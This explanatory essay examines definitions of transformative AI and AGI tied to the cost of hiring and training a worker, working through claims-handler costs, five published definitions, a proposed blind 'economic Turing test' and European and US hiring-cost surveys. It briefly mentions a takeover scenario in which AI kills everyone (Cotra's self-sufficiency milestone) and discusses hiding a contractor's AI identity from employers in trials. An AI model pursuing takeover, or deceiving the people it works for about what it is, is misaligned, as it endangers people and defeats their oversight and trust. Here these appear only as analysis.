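# Defining Transformative AI by the Cost of Hiring and Training a Worker

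## Why define transformative AI by the cost of a worker

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term refers to the size of AI's effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the work people can do. Funders, economists and governments plan around both ideas and need a way to tell when either has arrived. One proposal is that AI crosses the threshold once it can do a job for no more than an employer spends to hire, train and pay a person to do it.

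### A definition by effects

The common definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 was head of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The organization was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky preferred this to the older terms because they compare machines with human minds, while a funder mostly wants to know how many people a development will affect and how deeply. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to qualify, and still be useless at most jobs.

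The bar for transformative AI is very high, and readers kept missing that. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the changes that followed the industrial revolution were far larger than those from the Black Death or either world war. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine changed civilization as fundamentally as the industrial revolution did, so electricity alone would probably fall short of the bar. They also compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them ambiguous. Even the ones that mention the industrial revolution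 don't specify what would count as comparable to it.

Karnofsky's definition also has a timing problem that more precise wording would not fix. Britain's industrial revolution ran from roughly 1750 to 1850, and Muehlhauser suggests that its eventual impact may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when most of that impact had yet to happen. An observer who applied Karnofsky's test to steam power in 1810 would have had to answer "not yet", even if the transition was already almost certain. Cause is also hard to establish early. A technology precipitated a transition only if the transition would otherwise have come much later or not at all, and historians still argue over such claims. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that technologies with many uses often raise productivity only after people have made complementary inventions, so weak growth in the early years is little evidence against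 a large eventual impact.

Economists have tried to put numbers on the effects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports one such definition, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal: AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical rate. An earlier draft of their research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mentions another benchmark, annual growth in real output of 30 percent or more, about ten times the industrial-age average. These are much easier to apply than "comparable to the industrial revolution". But statisticians can measure growth only after it happens, and the three economists doubt that any single indicator has a point that would mark a sharp boundary. They also warn that governments that wait for the technology to mature may find it too late to soften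 the harm. For a conference they convened in September 2025, they avoided the problem by telling the contributing authors to assume the technology existed and work out what followed, according to their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

### From effects to the labor market

Tests of ability have the opposite fault. Anyone can run them early, but they may have little to do with the economy. Chess is the standard example. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from an AI-risk research institute, says that leading researchers in 1958 thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good treated grandmaster-level play as a sign that machine "ultra-intelligence" was close. Machines beat the best human players in the 1990s, but hardly anyone's work changed.

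People therefore wanted a definition that an observer could check early and that also bore on how the economy runs. Karnofsky conceded that his rough definition left a great deal to judgment, so he offered a more detailed one in the same 2016 post. It has three branches, and AI needs to satisfy only one. The science branch covers AI that could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that people later credit with driving a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. The AI-centered technology branch covers surveillance or autonomous weapons that drive such a transition themselves. The labor branch covers AI that can perform, unaided and at a cost in the same range as employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.

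Of the conditions in Karnofsky's detailed definition, only the one about labor doesn't require a revolution. The others require someone to decide in hindsight whether to credit AI with one, whereas an observer could in principle establish that the labor condition had been met in the year it happened. Karnofsky wrote the detailed definition partly so that a person could judge whether transformative AI had been developed. He thought anything that met it would quite likely meet the rough definition too, though he noted that neither strictly implies the other. AI could transform the world through a handful of scientific discoveries while still doing office work badly and at high cost, and it could match the cost of office workers for years before the economy looked any different.

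The labor market is a practical basis for defining transformative AI because employers already put a price on an hour of bookkeeping and an hour of nursing. Wages therefore offer a common scale for comparing different abilities, which no collection of puzzles and games can provide. Pay also makes up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so a cheap substitute for a large part of paid work would almost certainly affect the economy. The idea is also decades old. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 about machines that could substitute for any human function in an organization, and that he treated the matter in purely economic terms.

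Karnofsky's choice of 2016 matters because once machines take over a task, people mostly stop doing it, and it drops off any up-to-date list of human work. A threshold tied to current tasks therefore moves further away as AI advances. A threshold tied to a very old list is useless because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues remark, we have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did for a living in 1800. A list fixed in 2016 avoids both problems for a while. His wording about cost is less precise. "In the same range" as employing a human could refer to a salary or to everything an employer spends to get the work done, and the two differ by a good deal.

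### One claims handler

The job of an insurance claims handler shows what goes into the comparison. A handler might decide whether an insurer must pay for a flooded kitchen, and how much. *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists 29 tasks for this kind of work, including examining claim forms, reviewing police reports and medical bills, interviewing witnesses, entering payments on a computer system, consulting lawyers, attending mediations and negotiating settlements.

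A *task* is one such piece of work. A *job* is the set of tasks that one person performs, or is supposed to perform, for one employer. Our handler's job probably includes some of the 29 tasks and omits others, such as supervising colleagues. An *occupation* is a group of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. Our handler's occupation includes people with titles such as claims analyst, field claims adjuster and litigation claims representative. The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because AI may be able to do a task long before it can do a job. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, software can already evaluate photographs of damaged property and estimate the claim. That software cannot take a contested claim through mediation.

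Jobs can still disappear even if AI can't do all of any one job. If software takes over a third of the hours worked by each of an insurer's thirty claims handlers, and the insurer can redistribute the remaining work, twenty people can handle the same number of claims. We would miss those ten lost jobs if we looked only for an AI that could do the whole job. Counting only automated tasks could lead us to overestimate job losses, because saving time ten minutes at a time may never let the insurer cut a job.

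### What the handler costs

The median claims adjuster, examiner or investigator in the United States earned $78,000 in May 2025. The *full labor cost* to an employer is higher because it also includes benefits, payroll taxes and overhead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) reports that private employers spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026. Rosanes, in *One in three employer compensation dollars now goes to benefits*, breaks this down into $32.82 in wages and $14.07 in benefits, or about 43 cents of benefits for each dollar of wages. At that rate, the median claims handler costs a little over $111,000 a year in wages and benefits.

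This figure is rough. It overstates the cost by counting paid leave twice, since an annual salary already covers the handler's vacations and the government's benefits category includes paid leave too, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee benefits cost employers $13.58 per hour for private industry workers* (2025) shows. It also leaves out the desk, the software licenses and the supervisor's time. Pay varies within the occupation as well. The lowest-paid tenth of these workers earned less than $48,850 and the highest-paid tenth more than $117,040. Median pay was $59,800 at health insurers and $93,660 in the federal government. An AI system that cost as much as the occupation's median salary would look expensive at a health insurer and cheap at a federal agency, so a single occupation may contain many thresholds.

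Employers also pay for skill, some of which is useful only at their own firm. The economist Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of skill in the early 1960s and developed the idea in his book *Human Capital*. *General human capital* raises a worker's output at many firms, while *firm-specific human capital* raises it at only one. Our handler's grasp of state insurance law and construction costs is general, and in some states a licensing exam certifies part of it. Knowing how this particular insurer words its flood policies, which cases its managers want referred upward and how its claims system behaves is specific, and some of it is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down.

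Becker studied who pays for training. A firm that paid to teach general skills would risk losing the trainee to a rival, which could offer a higher wage because it had spent nothing on training. In a competitive labor market, trainees therefore pay for general training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. Rivals will not pay extra for skills specific to one firm, so workers have little reason to bear the whole cost of learning them, and the firm pays at least a share. It recovers that money later by paying the trained worker somewhat less than the worker is worth to it. Where people cannot easily change employers, firms have reason to pay for general training too. But Becker's main result still holds: an employer loses something when a trained worker leaves, and the wage does not show how much.

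By the time the handler is good at the job, the insurer has already spent this money. It is a *sunk cost*, one that no later decision can recover, so a firm trying to maximize profit should ignore it when deciding whether to keep the handler. The firm should still count the expense when deciding whether to fill an empty post. Suppose, for illustration, that hiring and training a new handler costs $20,000 and that handlers stay for four years, which comes to $5,000 a year. Filling the post then costs about $116,000 a year, while keeping a current handler costs $111,000. An AI system that could do the job for $114,000 a year would be cheaper than a new hire but more expensive than a current handler.

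The difference matters because insurers fill many posts. For a slightly wider group that includes auto damage appraisers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of 21,800 jobs between 2025 and 2035. It also projects about 21,600 openings a year over that period, all to replace people who leave. Insurers could therefore make the whole projected cut without dismissing anyone, by not replacing some of those who leave.

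### Whether AI could, and whether it does

The $114,000 system could exist without employers using it, so a definition could use either of two thresholds. A *feasibility threshold* is met when AI could do the work at the stated cost, and an *adoption threshold* is met only when employers have handed the work over. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his first version, which requires AI programs to be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. MIRI notes that Nilsson later said the jobs need not have been automated, as long as machines were capable of doing them. Part of his reason was that many present-day jobs would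 disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had.

Feasibility is the better early warning, since it can come years before any change in employment. It is also harder to observe, because it requires testing the AI on the work. MIRI suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each of a list of economically important jobs. Such exams partly exist for claims handling, in the states that license adjusters. But passing one would show general skill, not knowledge of the insurer's own policies and habits, which an employer has to teach.

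Public data on payrolls and job advertisements reflect adoption, but they are hard to interpret. A year with many floods and fires could raise employment among insurance claims handlers even as software took over more of their work. A fall in employment might likewise be due to a mild winter. Employers may also keep people on for reasons unrelated to what machines can do, such as a licensing rule or customers who insist on talking to a person.

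Anyone who wants to use the cost of a worker as a threshold therefore has to decide first what to compare: a task, a job or an occupation; a trainee or a veteran; work that AI could do or work that it already does. They then need to estimate what an employer spends on a person beyond the salary, including during the months when a new hire is still learning. They also need to estimate what the employer spends to get the same output from AI, including connecting the system to its records, setting it up to follow company rules and paying someone to check the results. With both estimates, they can work out the price at which the two costs are equal, for a vacant post and for a filled one. Since few outsiders see an insurer's books, they also need to decide what evidence would show that AI had become cheaper.

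## Definitions of general AI that use a hired worker as the yardstick

At least five definitions of general or transformative AI compare a machine with a hired worker. They differ on price, training, scope and proof, and leave some of these points open, so the same system could meet one definition and fail another.

Most definitions of AGI don't refer to employment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups definitions of AGI into families by what they count as the achievement. The performance family requires a system to beat people on a selected set of cognitive tasks. The psychometric family requires it to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities in an established theory of human intelligence. The skill-acquisition family measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Another family, which includes Google DeepMind's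 "levels of AGI", has no single threshold and places systems on a grid of depth and breadth. The economic family covers AI that does most or all paid work at least as well as people, usually for less money. Skeptics reject the idea of a shared threshold.

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, sorts 101 definitions of 69 terms into four groups: the form advanced AI might take, how developers might reach it, its effects on society, and its dangerous capabilities. Definitions based on a hired worker fall into more than one of these groups, because some describe what AI can do and others describe what happens to the economy.

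### The five definitions

The OpenAI Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't mention cost, so a system that outperformed accountants but cost $1,000 an hour could count toward meeting it, although few accountants would lose their jobs to it.

In 2022, the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, included a price in its definition of AGI. The fund was offering prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that would change or sharpen its beliefs about AI, including its estimate of a 20 percent chance of AGI by January 1, 2043. Hundreds of millions of dollars in grants depended on those beliefs. Nick Beckstead, then at the fund, asked contestants to picture a world in which, "for any human who can do any job", some computer program could do the same job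 for $25 an hour or less. The program could differ from job to job, and whole companies could consist of AI managers and AI workers. Beckstead would count AGI as developed once AI systems brought about a transformation as profound as the one in that world, even if they could not replace people in every job. The fund's team later resigned, FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

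A flat ceiling of $25 an hour is strict for some jobs and loose for others. It comes to $52,000 over a working year of 2,080 hours, less than half of what the median claims handler costs an insurer. But a worker who earns $15 an hour, with benefits at the average rate, costs an employer about $21 an hour, so an AI at $25 could meet the condition and still cost more than the worker.

Open Philanthropy revived the contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) replaced the flat ceiling with "roughly human cost or less", which varies by job. Their definition required AI that could do nearly all tasks of economic or strategic value, whereas Beckstead's had referred to jobs. It also required that the AI could "quickly and affordably be trained" to do those tasks, and is the only one of the five definitions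 to mention training. Schukraft and Favaloro were mainly concerned with the threat that advanced AI might pose to human survival, so they also welcomed essays about related concepts, including transformative AI.

The term "drop-in remote worker" comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected developers to remove the limits that kept chatbots from acting as agents, for example by giving them full use of a computer and enough working memory to absorb what a new employee learns during onboarding. The result would resemble a colleague who works from home. The term does not specify a price for such a system or the share of jobs it could do.

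A question on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, tries to supply the missing terms. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person hired at market rates does not count. A cheaper but slower AI might count, as might a faster but more expensive one, if employers would commonly have good reason to use it instead of hiring. The question's creator liked the concept partly because it allows for AGI that leaves the world much as it was, which Beckstead's rule excludes. A commenter proposed further conditions drafted by the chatbot Claude, including a success rate of at least 90 percent, no more supervision than an average person in the same role needs, and competence in at least three kinds of knowledge work.

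Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the existing economic Turing test in a July interview, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). An employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and "it turns out to be a machine rather than a person", the machine has passed for that role. To represent the whole labor market, Mann suggested a "market basket of jobs", like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. AI would count as transformative once it could pass for about 50 percent of "money-weighted jobs", meaning jobs weighted by their pay. He liked the test because he cared more about whether AI was changing society and the economy than about whether it could do literally everything.

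| Definition | Price ceiling | Do training and setup count? | Share of work | Feasibility or adoption | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | None | No mention | "Most economically valuable work" | Feasibility | Nobody specified |
| Future Fund (2022) | $25 an hour | No mention | Every job, or AI with equally large effects | Feasibility in the imagined world, actual effects in the rule | Nobody specified |
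| Open Philanthropy (2023) | Roughly human cost | Training must be quick and affordable; no mention of setup | Nearly all valuable tasks | Feasibility | Nobody specified |
| Drop-in remote worker (2024) | None in the phrase; on Manifold, market rates with an allowance for speed | Yes, by implication: "drop-in" means little setup | Remote jobs, no fixed share | Feasibility | Nobody specified; on Manifold, the question's author |
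| Economic Turing test (2025) | Whatever the employer will pay | Yes, if it falls within the trial | Half of jobs, weighted by pay | Feasibility, shown in trial hires | The employer |

The Future Fund appointed judges to compare essays, and it planned to have a panel of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) check their decisions. Only the economic Turing test leaves it to someone with money at stake to decide whether the machine is good enough.

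### Four hard cases

Four hypothetical AI systems each do their work slightly better than the typical worker and, apart from one drawback each, could do nearly every job.

| System | Charter | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | Drop-in remote worker | Economic Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour, but a year of integration in each firm | Yes | Yes, if only running costs count | Depends on what "trained" covers | No | No |
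| $60 an hour, starts tomorrow | Yes | No on price, perhaps on effects | No | Depends on the job | Yes in well-paid jobs |
| Half of every job, no whole job | Unclear | Probably not | No | No | No |
| More supervision than a human contractor | Probably not | Depends on the supervisor's pay | Depends on the supervisor's pay | No | Depends on the price |

The full price of the $15 system depends heavily on the size of the firm. If integration costs $200,000, spreading that over the first year's work adds about $96 an hour at an insurer with one claims handler and about $3 at an insurer with thirty, for totals of $111 and $18. Open Philanthropy's wording does not settle the case in which a developer trains the model quickly and cheaply but every customer needs a year to connect it, and Schukraft and Favaloro did not address it. The economic Turing test gives a clear answer, but one that could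 mislead badly. If every firm began integration in January, a three-month trial would fail everywhere by the end of March, yet the same firms could have working AI by the following January.

The $60 system costs more than the US private-sector average of $46.89 an hour. With benefits at the average rate, $60 an hour matches the cost of a worker with a salary of about $87,000, so employers would save money only in jobs that pay more than that. The system could still pass Mann's threshold, because that threshold weights jobs by pay. In an economy of eight clerks who each earn $50,000 and two lawyers who each earn $200,000, each group earns $400,000 in total. An AI that employers would choose only over the lawyers would therefore pass in half of money-weighted jobs, although employers would still choose people for eight of the ten jobs. The system might also qualify under Beckstead's rule, since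 researchers are expensive to hire and he thought that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably count as AGI.

The definitions come closest to agreeing on an AI that does half of every job, but their agreement is a problem. No employer would hire such a system in place of a person, so it would score zero on the economic Turing test. Yet firms in every industry might cut up to half their jobs by redistributing the remaining tasks, as the insurer with thirty claims handlers could. A definition that counted tasks and set the threshold at half would include this system. The Charter might include it too, but its wording is hard to apply. If "work" means whole jobs, the system does none of it. If "work" means tasks, half falls just short of "most", and a slightly better system would qualify.

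Under some definitions, supervision adds to a system's cost, while under others, needing more supervision than a human disqualifies the system. Suppose that the fourth system costs $10 an hour and its human supervisor costs $50. If it needs fifteen minutes of supervision an hour, the total is $22.50, which is under the Future Fund's ceiling. At thirty minutes, the total is $35, which is over it. Since human contractors need supervision too, a comparison with human cost should include only the extra minutes. Under the conditions that the Manifold commenter proposed, any extra supervision rules the system out, even if the system is so cheap that employers prefer it. An employer in an economic Turing test would weigh the extra supervision against the price.

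### What it would take to run the economic Turing test

Mann described the test in a few sentences, so an organizer would have to settle many details. Sampling is the easiest part. Statisticians could draw jobs at random with probability proportional to pay, so that a job paying $100,000 was twice as likely to be sampled as one paying $50,000. The share of sampled jobs that AI passed would then estimate the share of money-weighted jobs that it would pass. With 100 jobs, an estimate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and with 400 jobs about five. The organizer would also have to fix the date of the basket, for the same reason that Karnofsky tied his list of tasks to 2016.

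Each job also needs a comparison group, because employers don't keep every human contractor either. If they keep 60 percent of the people they try out, an AI that they keep half the time does almost as well. Telling 50 percent from 60 percent by the usual statistical standards takes nearly 400 trials in each group. A three-month trial of a claims handler costs almost $28,000 in pay and benefits, so the human group alone would cost close to $11 million for this one occupation, though the insurers would get three months of work from each person in return.

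Employers must not know which contractors are machines. The Manifold question describes some ways an AI could give itself away in an ordinary Turing test, where judges talk with both humans and AIs. An AI may type too fast or make too few typos, and an honest one will admit what it is when a judge asks. To prevent this, the question proposes editing and delaying the humans' replies and having the humans pose as AIs, so that everyone the judges question claims to be an AI. A commenter objected that nobody would ever run such a test.

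A workplace offers many more clues that a contractor is an AI than a chat window does, such as identity checks, tax forms and video calls. An organizer could supply human and AI contractors through one staffing agency, to employers who had agreed in advance to accept either. The agency would have to charge the same rate for both, since a different rate for the AI, such as $15 an hour, would reveal it. Employers would then judge only quality, so someone would have to check separately whether the AI's supplier could cover its costs at that rate. Human contractors would also have to work without AI, or the experiment would compare an AI with a person who uses one.

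Software could not take part in a blind trial for a job that requires a body. If the jobs people can do entirely remotely account for less than half of all pay, then no software could reach Mann's threshold in a blind test. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organization that tests AI systems, avoids this problem by reserving the term for AI that does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including intricate projects that take months.

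A trial of one to three months is long enough to catch a system that loses track of its task after a few hours, which a short conversation might miss. It is too short to catch errors that surface slowly, such as a wrongly refused flood claim that may lead to a lawsuit the following year. New hires are also still learning in their first months, so the employer would be comparing the AI with a beginner. But a longer trial would be out of date before it ended. Mann said in 2025 that new models were coming out every one to three months, so after a year the developer would have replaced the system several times.

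### Objections and replies

Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine may replace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching anything in human thought, as an automatic barrier replaces a parking attendant. A machine may also match human thought in work that nobody pays for. A definition based on labor markets therefore mixes a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. Aguilera Briones accepts that mixture in forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, but not in a definition that claims to measure cognition directly.

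The best defense, set out in the same paper, is that people care about AI's arrival largely because of what it will do to work, so a threshold tied to labor measures what matters. This is a sufficient answer for transformative AI, a term defined by effects, but only a partial one for AGI. A simple device can replace one occupation, but it is hard to see how a single system could replace people in nearly every job without general ability. However, Beckstead's wording does not require a single system, so thousands of narrow programs, each doing a different job, could together meet the $25 condition.

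The other main complaint is vagueness. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, notes that there is no standard way to define AI capabilities, and that people make do with terms such as "strong AI", "transformative AI" and "AGI". His complaint is about the whole vocabulary, but it also applies to definitions based on a worker. Aguilera Briones gave the Charter's definition a middling score on all five of the paper's criteria, which include whether competent judges could agree on a test and whether the definition specifies whom the AI must beat. The Charter's definition leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, and what it may cost. The paper reached no verdict on whether the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 amounted to AGI under the economic family of definitions, for lack of evidence that AI had broadly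 replaced labor. The scores are one author's judgment, and nobody else has yet checked them.

Informed people reach opposite conclusions from the same definition. The commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI or at least met the Charter's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, replied in January 2026 that it did not, noting that it could not yet run a profitable vending machine. OpenAI has not settled the matter. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had under an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

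The drop-in worker is just as hard to define. In 2026, Miessler wrote in *I Think AGI Just Happened* that he was 85 percent sure Claude Tag, a product a firm could install and treat as a knowledge worker, had met the best definition of AGI. He had always expected the breakthrough to come from a product rather than a better model, which makes sense if ease of setup is part of the definition.

Mann's reply to such disputes is that the exact thresholds don't matter much, because AI that could do half of money-weighted jobs would have massive effects on output and employment anyway. The choice of threshold would matter little if AI improved evenly, since it would then meet every reasonable definition at about the same time. But the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that AI's abilities are jagged, far above human level at some things and below it at others, so it could meet some definitions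 long before others.

Cunningham prefers to track how fast cost-efficiency improves in areas with decades of steady progress, such as transistor density, corn yields and data compression. A sudden acceleration would show that AI had become useful, and he expects it to come before any effect on employment. This measure is far less ambiguous than a definition of AGI, but it doesn't show whether particular workers, such as an insurer's staff, are at risk of losing their jobs. Cunningham's 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally* instead defines AGI very strictly, as AI that can do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He calculates that if the number of such AI workers doubled each year, output in standard economic models would soon roughly double each year too. He wonders whether people who expect modest growth mean something weaker by AGI.

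Cotra instead proposes the milestone of a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She argues that people can agree on a phrase such as "virtually all" cognitive tasks while imagining very different things, whereas a world that runs without humans is hard to misread. She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

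Cotra's milestone depends on what AI is actually used for, so AI that could run power plants would not be self-sufficient while people still ran them. She calls this "a feature rather than a bug" because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, since they face little consumer regulation and have a culture that welcomes new technology. Neither is obviously true of insurance, where some states license claims handlers, so insurers may take much longer to use AI for work it could do.

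A self-sufficient AI population would also come far too late to serve as a warning about jobs, since AI could by then do most of the world's essential work. But Cotra herself says that different purposes call for different milestones, and Toner likewise advises people to name the specific change they expect and explain why it would matter. For labor disruption, one such change would be an insurer filling a vacant claims job with AI because a new hire would cost more.

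## What it costs an employer to hire and train a worker

An insurer considering AI for a vacant claims job needs to know what it would cost to fill the job with a person. Wages and benefits are easy to look up. The one-off cost of hiring and training someone is harder to find because most of it never appears on an invoice. Managers spend hours on interviews, the new hire works slowly at first, and colleagues interrupt their own work to help. Estimates of this one-off cost range from less than a week's pay to almost three years' pay, largely because researchers count different things.

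### Search, adaptation and disruption

The most detailed figures come from Switzerland and Germany. Many skilled workers there learn their trade as apprentices, and researchers have long surveyed employers about whether it is cheaper to train an apprentice or to hire someone already qualified. Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, combined four of these surveys and split the cost of a new hire into three parts:

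hiring cost = search cost + adaptation cost + disruption cost

*Search cost* is what an employer spends on hiring until the contract is signed. It includes advertisements, outside recruiters' fees, and the time that managers and other staff spend choosing a candidate, valued at their hourly wages.

*Adaptation cost* is mostly the output a firm loses while a new hire is not yet fully productive. The researchers multiply the days the new hire takes to become fully productive by the average shortfall in productivity over that time and by the daily wage. They then add the cost of any outside courses and the new hire's pay for the days spent on them.

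*Disruption cost* is the time coworkers lose from their own work while showing the new hire what to do, valued at the coworkers' wages.

The respondent, usually the person in charge of training or personnel, answers for one occupation. Swiss respondents estimate the new hire's average shortfall in output directly. German respondents estimate how productive the new hire was at the start and how long the gap lasted, and the researchers assume steady improvement over that period. If a worker on €2,560 a month starts at 60 percent of normal output and needs four months to catch up, the shortfall is 40 percent in the first month, then 30, 20 and 10, which averages 25 percent. A quarter of four months' pay is €2,560, so the lost output costs the firm one month's wages.

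The table gives the averages for firms that do not train apprentices.

| Survey | Search | Adaptation | Disruption | Total | Months of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2009 | €3,520 | €12,000 | €4,270 | €19,780 | 3.5 |
| Switzerland, 2016 | €2,700 | €10,110 | €3,860 | €16,670 | 3.0 |
| Germany, 2012/13 | €930 | €3,410 | €3,980 | €8,320 | 3.9 |
| Germany, 2017/18 | €1,240 | €4,110 | €5,750 | €11,100 | 4.3 |

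Filling a skilled vacancy costs about a quarter of a year's salary in Switzerland and about a third in Germany. The Swiss totals are higher in euros only because Swiss wages are more than twice as high. Search is the smallest part of the cost in both countries, so better job boards or faster screening can save only a small share of the total. An earlier Swiss analysis, *Ten Facts You Need To Know About Hiring* (2015), similarly found an average cost of 16 weeks' wages, of which search made up 21 percent.

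### What the totals include and omit

*The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) found a much lower average in the 2007 German survey, about €4,700 or two months' pay, using answers from 1,001 firms with at least five employees. This includes recruitment (€1,640) and adaptation (€3,100) but not coworkers' time. Without disruption to coworkers, the 2012/13 figures are €4,340 for firms that do not train apprentices and €4,820 for firms that do. Hiring in Germany seems to have cost about the same in both surveys, and nearly all of the apparent doubling comes from counting coworkers' time.

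Hiring a skilled worker costs German firms an average of €13,689, according to *Apprenticeship training or external recruitment of skilled workers* by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB, 2026). The figure comes from the newest German survey, which covers more than 4,000 firms for 2022/23, and is based on the 2,668 firms that reported on their most recent skilled hire. Informal training by colleagues accounts for €6,448 of this, the new hire's lower output for €4,468 and the application process for €1,577. Costs rise with firm size, from €12,345 at firms with fewer than ten employees to €21,386 at firms with 500 or more.

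Half of these firms spent less than €5,700, so a few very expensive hires pull the average far above what a typical firm pays. An AI system worth buying for a firm with average hiring costs might therefore not be worth buying for most firms.

Even the full formula probably gives too low a figure. It values lost output at the worker's wage, which is correct only if experienced workers produce as much as they earn. If an experienced worker earns €2,560 a month and produces €3,200 of output, a new hire who produces 60 percent as much loses the firm €1,280 of output in the first month. The formula values that loss at 40 percent of the wage, or €1,024. Aepli and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of adaptation costs as a lower bound wherever firms pay workers less than they produce. Becker's theory predicts such a gap for workers with firm-specific skills.

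The formula also omits the output lost while a job stands empty. In 2022/23 German firms waited about four months longer than they wanted to for a new skilled worker to start, and the smallest firms waited about 19 weeks. BIBB notes that firms may turn away orders in that time, but nobody has put a reliable price on the loss. AI that could start sooner would avoid some of this loss, so the three-part formula somewhat understates the case for AI.

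### Why the tenth hire costs more than the first

A firm that needs several people at once may also pay more per hire than the average. Muehlemann and Pfeifer found that when the number of hires rises by 10 percent, total hiring cost rises by about 13.3 percent. Economists call this cost *convex* because each additional hire costs more than the one before. If total cost is proportional to the number of hires raised to the power 1.33, the *marginal cost*, or the cost of one more hire, is 1.33 times the average. A firm that has hired ten people at an average of €4,700 would pay roughly €6,300 for an eleventh. For firms that hired 20 or more, the estimated marginal cost reached €7,000.

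The cost per hire probably rises with the number of hires because suitable candidates run out. Firms that hired more people spent more per hire on advertising, and their new hires started further behind experienced staff. Competition for workers also raises costs. German firms that could not fill a vacancy within eight weeks had hiring costs 75 percent higher in 2012/13, and 58 percent higher in 2017/18, than firms that could. In Switzerland, *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found average costs of 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on the size of the firm, and marginal costs of up to 24 weeks' wages. It also found that average costs fell by more than 5 percent for each additional percentage point of unemployment.

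The evidence that each additional hire costs more than the last is fairly weak. Most of it compares different firms at one time, and firms that hire a lot may be worse places to work, where recruiting is always expensive. Manning's survey *Imperfect Competition in the Labour Market* (2010) cites French studies in which the cost of each additional hire falls, though those studies exclude the time staff spend on recruitment.

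If each additional hire costs more than the last, AI has the best chance of undercutting people when an employer is growing quickly or when skilled workers are scarce. An insurer replacing one claims handler can compare AI with the average cost of hiring and training a worker, but one that needs twenty more after a season of floods should use the marginal cost.

### American employers' estimates

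There is less evidence from the United States. *Employee Replacement Costs* (Dube, Freeman and Reich, 2010) used a survey of 1,080 Californian workplaces in 2003 and 652 in 2008; 358 workplaces took part both times. For each type of job, employers gave a single estimate of the cost of replacing a worker, including separation, recruitment, screening and on-the-job learning. The average was about $4,000, ranging from about $2,000 for manual workers to $7,000 for professionals and managers.

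At the average workplace in the Californian survey, replacing a worker cost 9 percent of a year's pay, about a quarter of the German figure. Some of the difference is probably real, since the Californian survey included many low-skilled jobs and the German one covered only skilled workers. But the Californian question did not mention coworkers' time, the largest item in Germany, and a manager who has to name one figure may easily forget it. Costs were very uneven, as in Germany, and the median workplace spent only 2 to 4 percent of a year's pay.

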